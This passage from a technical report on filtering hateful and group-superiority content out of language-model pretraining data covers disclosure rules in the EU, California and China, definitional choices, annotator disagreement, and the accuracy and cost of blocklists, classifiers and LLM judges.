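Hateful text, forbidden criticism of the state and other violations all count towards the same 5% threshold, so it can't serve as a measure of hateful content. A forum with 4% hateful text and no other violations would pass, while an archive with no hateful text would fail if 6% of its pages criticised the state in forbidden ways. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a draft of the pretraining specification, includes a note that safety in the draft covers censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

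#### Checks on the filtered data

Under the general standard's reference method, people read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, at least 98% of which must pass.

The hate filter in the invented corpus left 8,000 hateful documents among the 9.93 million it kept. A sample of 4,000 would contain about three of them, and the pass mark allows 160 failures. Without the hate filter, hateful documents would still account for only about 20 failures. The software check could be even weaker. A provider that reused its own hate classifier at the same threshold would find nothing, since the filter had already removed every document the classifier flags.

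The pretraining specification has a much stricter check. Assessors sample at least 1,000 processed documents, and none may contain harmful text unless the provider has recorded it and kept it out of training. Hateful text alone would make the filtered corpus fail this check about 55% of the time. An assessor's verdict could depend on which of the two checks they used.

### What an outsider would learn about the hate filter

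The next table applies the minimum requirements to the invented filter, which removed 70,000 documents, 42,000 of them hateful.

| Fact about the filter | EU summary | Californian documentation | Records shown to a Chinese assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer filtered the data | Yes, if the filter targets illegal content | Yes | Yes |
| The purpose was to remove hateful text | Perhaps, under "illegal content" | Yes, in general terms | Yes, as part of a wider category |
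| The filter used a classifier | In general terms | No | Yes |
| It removed 70,000 documents | No | No | Probably, under "results" |
| 28,000 of those were harmless | No | No | No |
| It missed 8,000 hateful documents | No | No | Only a pass rate for all risks together |

A developer could publish the same EU and Californian summaries even if its filter had removed ten times as many documents. The newspaper couldn't learn from either summary that the filter had removed its court report. The Chinese assessor sees far more, but is looking for harmful text that remains after filtering and has no reason to count the harmless text that the filter removed.

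### Compliance so far

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for the EU's public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored four summaries from other developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, against 242 criteria. Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency. Phi-4 got 33%, though Microsoft may not have meant the document as an official summary. When answering a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information. The scores measure only how well each developer completed the form, so they can't show whether its filters worked.

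The larger companies began to publish once enforcement was close. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that by 2 August 2026, when enforcement began, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing. The group found the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral only after a long manual search. Maynard, who compares the summaries, found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI all answered "yes" to every category of source: public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic data. The form allows this, but it leaves readers with little to compare.

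The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August the office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers. It may check whether a provider completed the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

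OpenAI and Anthropic's early disclosures under California's AB 2013 described their training data broadly and gave no details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI sued the state's attorney general in December 2025 to block the law. On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it. The lawyer Loring (2026) notes that the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July the campaign group CAIDP expected a ruling by the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

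China's standards are harder to judge from outside because the records aren't public. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

### Trade secrets, cost and the case for more detail

xAI argues that its datasets, and the way it uses them, are valuable precisely because competitors don't know about them. It called the Californian law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company has nevertheless published an EU summary. The two laws differ on one point that matters to its case: California requires the sources or owners of datasets, while the EU lets providers keep the names of licensed and little-known private datasets to themselves. A rival could learn something from a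 list of suppliers, so the objection has some force there.

The Commission accepted much of this argument when it wrote the template. It used wide size bands and kept the section on filtering vague partly to protect trade secrets, and it allowed small companies a shorter domain list to reduce their work.

Supporters of disclosure reply that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide what the public learns. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in the appeal, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Blankvoort and colleagues want a more structured template because free-text answers vary too much to compare easily.

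The Commission's template also provides too little detail to meet the Commission's own aims. The Commission hopes the summaries will help researchers assess the risks of training data and help companies that build on a model guard against discrimination. For a hate filter, both groups would need the definition of hateful content, the number of documents removed, and estimates of how many removals were mistaken and how many hateful documents remain. Publishing these would reveal almost nothing to competitors about where the data came from or in what proportions the developer mixed it. The AI Office could confidentially examine anything more sensitive, such as the classifier.

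The extra work would be modest for a developer who already audits its filters. The counts are in the log, and the estimates come from the same sample of about 2,000 documents that its auditors already read. A developer who has never taken such a sample would have to start doing so, which is a burden for a small team working in dozens of languages.

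## Defining hateful and group-superiority content

Every figure for the hypothetical hate filter, including its 60% precision and the 8,000 documents it missed, depends on what counts as hateful. Two annotators (people who label texts) applying a usable definition should give the same page the same label. The definition also has to cover books, sermons and essays, whereas most research on detecting hate speech deals with short social media posts.

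### Two treaties and their limits

Two United Nations treaties offer a starting point. Article 4 of the *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) requires states to outlaw "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", along with incitement to racial discrimination and violence. The convention covers race, colour, descent, and national or ethnic origin, but not religion. Article 20 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) covers national, racial and religious hatred, but doesn't mention superiority. It prohibits advocacy of such hatred only when this amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

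Suppose a calm essay argues that one race is born to govern another. Article 4 covers the essay because spreading the idea is enough. Article 20 covers it only if it also incites discrimination, hostility or violence. If the essay ranks the followers of two religions instead, it may fall under neither article. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 35* (2013) narrows this gap a little by including hatred, such as antisemitism and some forms of Islamophobia, against ethnic groups whose religion differs from the majority's.

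Some states accept these duties only as far as their own free-speech guarantees allow. The United States ratified the racial discrimination convention in 1994 but accepted no obligation to restrict speech that its constitution protects (United Nations Treaty Series, 1994). *US Ratification of International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* reproduces a similar reservation that the country had attached to Article 20 two years earlier. Japan limits its duties under Article 4 in much the same way, according to its entry in *Reservations and Declarations*. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017) lists 17 states with reservations or declarations on Article 20, but ten of these concern only the article's separate ban on war propaganda.

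Criminal law also sets a high threshold. *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022) defines advocacy as requiring an intention to promote hatred publicly, and incitement as creating an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center lists six factors: context, speaker, intent, content and form, reach, and likelihood of harm.

A definition for filtering data can omit most of these tests because filtering doesn't punish anyone. The tests would also be hard to apply, since the text extracted from a web page rarely reveals its audience or the author's standing. A racist tract from the 1890s may pose no imminent risk to anyone, but a model can still learn its claims. Developers can take the list of groups and the idea of superiority from the treaties without adopting the criminal thresholds.

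The free-speech objection still applies to filters, since a filter built on a broad definition could remove a lot of lawful political and religious argument. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination itself warns that governments have used vague speech restrictions against the groups the convention protects.

### Kinds of hateful content

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements. Four of these make up their basic definition: a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic the target's group shares. The last element separates hateful content from ordinary abuse. Narrow definitions, such as those in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), exclude profanity and insults unrelated to anyone's identity.

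Melis and colleagues advise against using "protected groups" as the defining test, because annotators would then need a definition of that term, which varies with law and culture. Describing the link and listing the groups as examples is better.

Slurs and open threats are the easiest hostile content to recognise. Dehumanisation treats people as less than human, for instance by comparing them to vermin or a disease. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) labels dehumanisation separately from "animosity", which means implicit or subtle abuse.

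Superiority claims are often written in polite or scholarly language. An annotator looking for anger will miss them, so the guidelines should say that tone doesn't matter. *Factoring Hate Speech* (2023) has separate labels for contempt in a neutral tone and abuse in emotional language. *ExPO-HM* (2025) turns long annotation guidelines for hateful memes into a short list of questions, including whether a meme presents a group as inferior, less worthy or less important.

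*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) puts claims that a group is inferior and claims that the writer's own group is superior in one category. Only 241 (about 6%) of the 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets that the researchers first sorted by type fell into it. The share may well be higher in web documents, which have room for longer arguments, so a definition developed on tweets could neglect such claims.

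Under the criteria in *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), a conspiracy theory must claim, without credible evidence, that a specific group is secretly coordinating for harmful ends. An article about a documented plot by named officials wouldn't qualify, but one that attributes the plot to everyone of the officials' ethnicity probably would.

Implied hate is the least visible kind. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of labelled Persian tweets, describes it as hostility expressed through cultural references, sarcasm or insinuation, without slurs or open statements of hatred. For example, an author might list crimes by members of one minority and leave readers to draw the conclusion. A document can contain several of these kinds, so annotators should record all that apply.

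The developer also has to decide whether to treat a superiority claim without any attack as hateful. In the invented corpus the developer does, but annotators give these claims their own label so that the developer can count them separately or change the rule later.

### Racial framing

Claims of racial superiority rank people by birth, so nobody can leave the lower group. The convention's preamble calls any doctrine of racial superiority "scientifically false, morally condemnable, socially unjust and dangerous".

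Race science presents a ranking of groups as a measurement. Annotators only need to judge what the author concludes from the biology, not the biology itself. A tract that uses average skull sizes to argue that some people deserve fewer rights makes a superiority claim, while a medical paper can report that a gene variant is more common in one population without ranking anybody.

Essays that assert inherited differences in intelligence between races but draw no conclusion about anyone's worth or rights fall between these two. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination considers even controversial academic debate legitimate if it does not incite hatred, contempt, violence or discrimination. A second annotator should check such essays for an implied ranking.

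Claims of inherited rank need not mention race. A writer might argue that some families should govern and others should do menial work because of their ancestry. The convention's list of grounds includes descent, and a filter's definition should include it too.

In a demographic-threat text, the author presents a group's presence or growth as a danger, regardless of what its members do. Articles on birth rates or the costs of immigration don't meet this definition, and neither does an argument for lower immigration from everywhere. A demand to end immigration by people of certain races does meet it. ElSherief and colleagues class one such tweet as a threat to the group's rights. They have a separate category for texts that cast the majority as the real victims of racism.

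### Religious framing

People can usually join or leave a religion, so annotators can't rely on claims about birth. They need to look at what a text says about believers separately from what it says about their beliefs.

Criticism of doctrine is not hateful, however harsh. A page may argue that a scripture is false, that one of its laws is cruel, or that a religious leader is a fraud. But a page that claims everyone raised on that scripture is cruel attacks believers. The UN committee similarly says that states shouldn't punish commentary on religious doctrine or criticism of religious leaders.

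Governments disputed this distinction for years. According to von Kessler's *Same Horse, Different Color*, members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation began campaigning in the late 1990s for international recognition of "defamation of religion". Western democracies and human rights groups objected. The eventual compromise, a UN resolution followed by a plan of action, dealt with hatred of people on religious grounds. Von Kessler still sees a danger to religious and political minorities in treating defamation of religion as hate speech.

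Many faiths also claim to be the only true one, and some teach that unbelievers will not be saved. These claims about truth and the afterlife become group-superiority claims when an author concludes that believers are worth more as human beings or should rule over others. The same applies to divine election, the belief that God has chosen a people. In many texts, election brings duties or a special relationship with God. An annotator should label it a superiority claim only if the author reads it as a right to dominate other people.

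Another common religious framing is collective guilt, where the author blames all living members of a faith for an act that some of their predecessors committed, or supposedly committed, centuries ago. Other texts portray believers as dangerous simply because of their faith, so that even an ordinary neighbour is treated as its secret agent. A report on a named extremist organisation does neither unless the author extends the accusation to everyone who shares its religion.

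It can help to ask whether the accusation would still apply to someone who had left the faith. If it would, the author is treating religion as ancestry, as much antisemitic writing does, and annotators should record both framings.

### A decision tree for use and mention

The definition still has to distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement into ten yes-or-no questions, including whether a text targets a group, whether it contains a slur, and whether the speaker endorses the message or merely quotes it. A language model answers each question separately, and a small decision tree combines the answers.

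The team compared the checklist with asking the same model directly whether a text was hate speech. Across eight models and five test collections, the checklist did better in 37 of 40 comparisons. With the largest model on the HateXplain collection, the chance of ranking a hateful post above a harmless one rose from 61% with the direct question to 80% with the checklist. The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its prompts included examples and its decision tree was trained on human labels, while the direct question used neither.

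Girón and colleagues fitted the tree to existing labels because each collection follows its own definition. A developer who filters one corpus has only one definition, and can write the tree by hand:

1. Does any passage concern people as members of a racial, ethnic, religious or similar group? If the document concerns only a doctrine, a government or one person's conduct, label it "not hateful".
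2. Does such a passage, openly or by implication, insult, threaten or dehumanise the group, claim that another group is worth more or should rule it, accuse it of collective guilt or a secret plot, or call for its exclusion? If not, label the document "not hateful".
3. Does the author endorse the passage? If the author quotes, reports, studies, rebuts or mocks it, or reclaims a slur, label the document "mention". If the answer isn't clear, label it "unclear" and ask another annotator.
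4. Label the remaining documents "hateful". Record the passage, the kind of content, the framing, and whether the hostility is open or implied.

The "mention" label corresponds roughly to what Mendu and colleagues call "topical", and the "hateful" label to what they call "toxic". The table applies the tree to eight invented documents.

| Document | Deciding point | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An 1890s book that ranks races by skull size and says the highest should govern, with no editor's notes | The author endorses the ranking | Hateful: superiority, racial |
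| The court report that quotes a racist leaflet | The journalist reports the leaflet | Mention |
| A page of scripture in which God chooses a people and gives them laws | No claim of greater worth or a right to rule | Not hateful |
| A modern sermon that reads this passage as a right to rule neighbouring peoples | The preacher endorses the claim | Hateful: superiority, religious |
| A blog post that explains a conspiracy theory about a minority and rebuts it | The blogger opposes the theory | Mention |
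| A short story that ridicules its bigoted narrator | The joke is on the narrator | Mention |
| A memoir whose author proudly uses a slur for their own group | The author has reclaimed the slur | Mention |
| A courteous policy essay that calls a minority's birth rate a danger and proposes ending its citizenship | The author endorses exclusion | Hateful: demographic threat, racial |

The book's age doesn't change its label, although the developer may decide to treat historical sources differently. A modern edition with a critical introduction would count as a mention, but software that splits books into pieces might process the racist chapters without the introduction.

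Some other pages of scripture contain commands to destroy an ancient people. If a website presents such a passage without comment, it is hard to say whether anyone is endorsing it. Annotators shouldn't have to settle this page by page, so the developer could mark known sacred texts in the metadata and make one decision for all of them. Commentary that applies such a command to a living group is clearly hateful.

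For satire, annotators need to ask who the joke targets. ElSherief and colleagues do not exempt irony, because hate groups often use it as a disguise. Quotation marks don't prove that a page mentions hateful content rather than endorsing it, since a page may consist entirely of approving quotations, or of racist remarks that somebody selected and posted without comment.

*Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) defines counterspeech as a response that undermines hateful speech or supports its target, and a reclaimed slur as one that people use for their own group. Annotators can often recognise counterspeech from the text alone, but they may need to know who the author is to recognise a reclaimed slur, and the extraction software may have deleted the byline. Automated filters often misclassify such texts.

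Even a careful definition may not change a model's answers as the developer expects. Melis and colleagues tried more and less detailed definitions on three language models and three collections of posts. With more detail, models sometimes missed fewer hateful posts and sometimes raised fewer false alarms, and the effect differed between models. A developer should therefore test the wording on the model that will apply it.

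### When annotators disagree

Training and clear guidelines help annotators agree, but some disagreement remains. The *ParsHate* team tested its guidelines on 250 tweets, and then three native speakers labelled each of 10,000 tweets. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 on implicit hate. ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants on seven small batches of tweets before having them sort implicit hate into types. The assistants reached a kappa of 0.61 on a test of 150 tweets and 0.55 on another test halfway through the work.

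Some of this disagreement depends on who the annotators are. Girón and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, report that annotators' demographics and group membership shape their labels. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hate-speech classifiers reproduce their annotators' stereotypes. Neither team measured these effects itself or reports how large they are.

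Even a moderate difference in how groups judge content could change many labels. Suppose that, under the same guidelines, 80% of a targeted group's members would call a certain document hateful, but only 30% of other people would. By majority vote, a panel of three members would label it hateful about 90% of the time, a panel of three outsiders about 22% of the time, and a panel of one member and two outsiders about 43% of the time.

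Majority voting hides disagreement between annotators. In the first round of labelling for *Latent Hatred*, three crowd workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate. At least two agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. About half of the tweets therefore have a majority label that one worker did not choose.

The alternative is to keep every vote and train the classifier on the proportions. Let *q* be the share of annotators who called a text hateful and *p* the classifier's score. A common loss for this purpose is

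−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If two of three annotators call a document hateful, training on the majority label pushes its score towards 1. Training on the votes pushes it towards 0.67, and the invented filter, which removes documents at 0.80 or above, would then keep it.

Majority voting is simpler and corrects an occasional careless answer, and a filter eventually has to keep or remove each document anyway. But in a two-to-one vote, the dissenting annotator can have been careless or can have been the only one who understood a coded reference, and the two cases can't be told apart from the majority label. Keeping the individual votes at least shows which documents need more annotators, preferably including members of the group concerned. Group membership is sensitive personal information, so annotators should be free not to disclose it.

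Asking annotators for reasons can make their votes more informative. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences, and let them describe what harm might follow from keeping it and from removing it. The students agreed on 85% of the removal decisions, with a kappa of only 0.46, but their answers gave the team a list of the harms of each choice. Annotators using the decision tree could note which question decided their vote. If they often disagree about endorsement, the developer should rewrite the third question.

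Once three people have read each document, storing their individual votes takes little extra work and lets the developer report a range for the filter's precision. Suppose three annotators read 200 documents that the invented filter removed. At least one annotator calls 150 of them hateful, at least two call 120 hateful, and all three call 90 hateful. The filter's precision is then 75% if one vote is enough, 60% by majority vote, and 45% if the vote must be unanimous.

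## Detecting hateful content in billions of documents

One person working full time at three minutes a document would need about 250 years to apply the decision tree to the invented corpus. Developers use software instead, from simple word lists to large language models. Word lists need the least computation but respond only to vocabulary. Large language models need the most, but they can also take account of who is speaking and why, which matters for a page like the court report. Some pipelines have no separate detector for hate. Reflection filtered adult content and personal data out of its corpus, but *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

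### Word and site blocklists

A word blocklist filter removes any document that contains a word on a list. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how C4's developers removed every page containing any word on a public list of obscenities. The method takes very little computation, and a developer can always see which word caused a removal. But many listed words have innocent uses. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that a common insult for women always referred to female dogs or other animals.

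One remedy is to require several matches. *What's in the Box?* counted a site as hateful only if it contained at least three listed phrases. The court report could still be counted as hateful if the leaflet's two sentences contain three slurs.

Word lists also miss hatred expressed in ordinary words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found that about 13% of the hateful tweets in a sample collected without searching for slurs contained no word from a list of known hate words. The share could well be higher in sermons and essays. C4 was filtered with a word list, but hateful pages are no rarer there than in unfiltered Common Crawl, according to Mendu and colleagues' labels.

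Site blocklists work well for forums devoted to hatred, but they miss hateful pages on ordinary sites and on sites too new to be listed. Arnett and colleagues add that the usual lists mainly reduce pornography.

### Linear classifiers on word fragments

A linear classifier learns from labelled examples which pieces of text tend to occur in hateful documents. The free program fastText can break words into overlapping fragments of a few letters and give each fragment a vector (a list of numbers). It averages the vectors in a text to get *x̄* and calculates a score between 0 and 1:

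*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x̄* + *b*))

Training sets the fragment vectors, the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Fragments help detect disguised slurs, because a slur with one letter changed still shares some fragments with the original. The arithmetic is simple enough to run on ordinary processors across a whole crawl.

*Dolma* (2024) trained two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for adult content, on a public collection of toxic comments. It scored each sentence separately and deleted those above a threshold, so the court report might lose only its two quotations.

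Averaging discards word order, so in the simplest version of the method, "the judge called the author vermin" and "the author called the judge vermin" get the same score. A linear classifier is therefore poor at distinguishing text that uses hateful language from text that quotes or discusses it.

### Fine-tuned transformer classifiers

A transformer represents each token based on the tokens around it, so "vermin" in a pest-control guide gets a different representation from "vermin" in a racist leaflet. To build a classifier, a developer takes a transformer already trained on general text, adds a small layer that outputs a score for each label, and continues training on labelled documents. *Apertus* uses a variant that needs less compute. It turns each document into a vector with a multilingual transformer, then trains only a small two-layer network per language to classify the vectors.

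These classifiers can learn that a phrase such as "the defendant wrote" changes the meaning of what follows, but only if their training data contain enough examples. Many process only 512 tokens at a time.

Arnett and colleagues built a classifier called Celadon for old books and newspapers. It labelled 100,000 samples in 5 minutes on an H100, while the language model it learned from took 205 minutes. At those speeds, and with texts of similar length, the invented corpus would take Celadon about 8 hours and the language model about 340 hours.

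### Large language models with a written rubric

A developer can also give a large language model a rubric that defines hateful content and ask for a label and a short reason. The model can follow an argument across paragraphs and recognise a rebuttal. The developer can also change the definition without relabelling thousands of examples.

Small models are unreliable at detecting harmful content. Maini and colleagues had several score pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The Llama models produced output in the wrong format about a quarter of the time. After the team fixed this, the models often gave 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers rated 0. One gave a 4 to an article about home-made robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

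Larger models do better but take too much compute to run on a whole crawl, so developers often use one as a teacher. It labels a sample, and a much smaller classifier, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Gan and colleagues averaged the scores of several large models, using a rubric that included harmful content, and trained a student with 0.3 billion parameters. A student also learns its teacher's mistakes. Arnett and colleagues had human labels for only 15 passages when they chose and instructed Celadon's teacher, which is very few for a classifier meant to cover nine languages.

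### Turning chunk scores into a document score

A classifier that reads 512 tokens at a time has to process a long document in chunks, and the developer needs a rule for combining the chunk scores. Maini and colleagues take the highest score because they want to miss as little as possible. *It's All Training* (2026) averages the scores of up to four chunks from the start of each document, but it measures educational value. An average suits that purpose because a textbook with one dull page is still educational.

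The maximum produces more false alarms as documents get longer. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of *k* chunks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*k*

The chance of at least one false positive is 0.2% for a two-chunk news story but about 18% for a 100,000-token book, which has 195 chunks. Errors within one book tend to occur together, so the real figure for the book would be lower, but a history of racism would still be much more likely to be wrongly flagged than a short article on the subject.

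Averaging the chunk scores instead can miss a hateful passage in a long document. If one chunk in a 20-chunk forum archive scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.02, the average is 0.07 and the filter keeps the archive. Averaging would also keep the court report, though. If the half with the quotations scores 0.83 and the other half 0.05, the average is 0.44, which is below the threshold of 0.80.

Small chunks can also separate a quotation from the words that attribute it. A chunk of 500 characters holds about 80 words, so it might contain the leaflet's sentences but nothing about the trial. A developer can store the maximum score, the average score and the number of high-scoring chunks, then test which combination works best on labelled long documents.

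### Separating discussion from promotion

Mendu and colleagues built their detector for whole web pages. Their taxonomy covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is "safe" if it has nothing to do with the harm, "topical" if it discusses the harm and "toxic" if it promotes it. For example, a history of riots is topical, and a page that spreads ethnic hatred is toxic.

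The team first needed pages with reliable labels. It used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to narrow a million Common Crawl pages to about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms. From these it chose a varied set of 491 pages, including some unrelated ones. Two experts labelled each page independently, then discussed their disagreements. They found that 43 pages promoted hate or violence and 59 only discussed it.

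The team then wrote the labelling prompt, called TTP (Topical and Toxic Prompt). It contains guidelines for distinguishing between discussing and promoting a harm, worked examples, and an instruction to reason before answering. The prompt depends heavily on the model it was written for. Using it, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages in the expert set, Gemma 2 found 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3%.

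Next, GPT-4o applied TTP to the 3 million pages behind the team's prevalence figures, given earlier. The team selected 258,000 of them to train and test a classifier, leaving out most of the safe pages so that the harmful ones weren't swamped. (The paper's figures for the three parts, 253,000 for training and 14,000 each for development and testing, add up to 281,000, so at least one number is wrong.)

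The resulting classifier, HarmFormer, is a transformer with 149 million parameters that reads up to 1,024 tokens. It has a separate output for each kind of harm. The table compares its results on toxic pages with those of the prompt. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are.

| Toxic pages | TTP precision (against experts) | TTP recall (against experts) | HarmFormer precision (against TTP) | HarmFormer recall (against TTP) | HarmFormer F1 |
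|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any harm | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer's overall F1 is 0.85, but its weakest result is for hate. It missed more than half of the pages that TTP had labelled as promoting hate or violence, and about two in five of its flags in this category were wrong. Its performance against human judgement could be worse, because TTP missed 39% of such pages in the expert set. The 39% figure is rough because it is based on at most 43 pages, and the team had refined the prompt on the same set.

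Most of HarmFormer's false positives were what Mendu and colleagues call "reporting" pages, which repeat somebody's hateful statement without endorsing it. The labeling prompt also misclassifies these pages, so some of the training labels were probably wrong. The court report is a page of this kind. The taxonomy has the right category for such pages, but the classifier often fails to assign them to it.

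#### HateBERT before and after fine-tuning

Mendu and colleagues also tested HateBERT, a transformer from 2021 built to detect abusive language in English. As released, it had a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.39 on toxic pages of all kinds. After fine-tuning on the new labels, these rose to 0.85, 0.78 and 0.81.

The test also covered pornography, self-harm and illegal activity, so it doesn't fairly measure how well the original HateBERT detects hate, and much of the improvement may have come from learning the new categories. Still, the fine-tuned models scored similarly. Two other transformers scored 0.82 and 0.83 with the same input length, and doubling that length raised the better one's score to 0.85. This version became the final HarmFormer. These results suggest that a developer with a small budget would do better to spend it on good labels for the right kind of text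 than on a better base model.

### Ordinary text and other languages

Test sets usually contain far more hate than ordinary text. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference this makes, using random samples of all the tweets posted on one day in September 2022. The samples covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labeled each of the 240,000 tweets. On average, 0.7% were hateful, close to the rate in the invented corpus.

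The team measured average precision, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. Public detectors averaged 87.2% on a set of short, purpose-written test sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Guessing would score about 0.7% on the tweets.

Ordinary rudeness caused many of the false alarms. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, about a third were offensive but not hateful. Some of the high-scoring neutral tweets quoted or mentioned hate speech, as the court report does.

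The best detector for each language averaged 23.1% on the European languages and 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The amount of labelled data for a language did not predict performance, but detectors did better where the groups targeted in academic datasets matched those targeted in real tweets. A larger dataset may therefore not improve a poor detector if it covers hatred of the wrong groups.

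Tonneau and colleagues also found that specialised classifiers usually beat two prompted language models. The language models were from 2024 and had 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Tweets also lack the context that a full web page provides.

Many languages have no detector. HarmFormer covers only English. Celadon covers nine languages, all European, counting Latin. The Apertus classifiers cover eight European languages and Chinese, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) notes that the developers left data in low-resource languages unchanged.

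### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

The hypothetical filter in earlier sections, with a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 0.28%, is optimistic given these results. Suppose a developer has a weaker classifier, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 40,000 of the 50,000 hateful documents. It also flags 1% of the 9.95 million harmless ones, or 99,500, so its precision is only about 29%.

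The general formula, with prevalence π, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, is

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

The same classifier would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the documents are hateful, 81% if 5% are, and 7% if 0.1% are. Developers often report a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that this curve can't show the drop in precision, because neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on prevalence. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives an extreme example from language identification, in which a search for 10,000 pages in a rare language among 100 billion, with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, returns about 10 million wrong pages and has a precision of 0.1%.

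#### Adding a second stage

The usual remedy is to have a slower, more accurate judge check everything the classifier flags. Suppose a large language model keeps 95% of the truly hateful documents and clears 90% of the harmless ones:

| Stage | Hateful documents | Harmless documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 40,000 | 99,500 | 29% | 80% |
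| Confirmed by the judge | 38,000 | 9,950 | 79% | 76% |

The language model judge reads 139,500 documents, or 1.4% of the corpus. At the speeds Arnett and colleagues measured, this would take about 5 hours, plus 8 for the classifier. Running the judge on the whole corpus would take 340 hours. The first step can also be a method that takes less compute than a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which targets dangerous knowledge rather than hate, a blocklist selects documents for a transformer classifier to review, and the whole filter adds less than 1% to the compute used for training.

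The 90% figure has to be measured on documents that the classifier flagged, because these are harder to judge than random ones. If the judge also misclassifies reporting as endorsement and clears only half of the harmless documents, precision falls to 43%. No judge can recover the 10,000 hateful documents that the classifier missed.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, saves more computation by using a language model to judge only documents that score between 0.1 and 0.5. It accepts those that score lower and rejects those that score higher. This would be risky for detecting hate, because the court report scores 0.83 and the toolkit would reject it without using the language model.

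A recent audit suggests that high scores need checking too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran the safety classifier released by Maini and colleagues on 1.15 trillion tokens, which took 579 GPU-hours, and then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 documents that had received the classifier's highest score. Claude agreed with that score for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% as benign. Typical mistakes included website registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. The classifier covers many harms besides hate, and the text came from a corpus that others had already filtered. Severe pages were probably very rare in it, and false alarms outnumber correct detections when such pages are rare enough.

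### Setting the threshold

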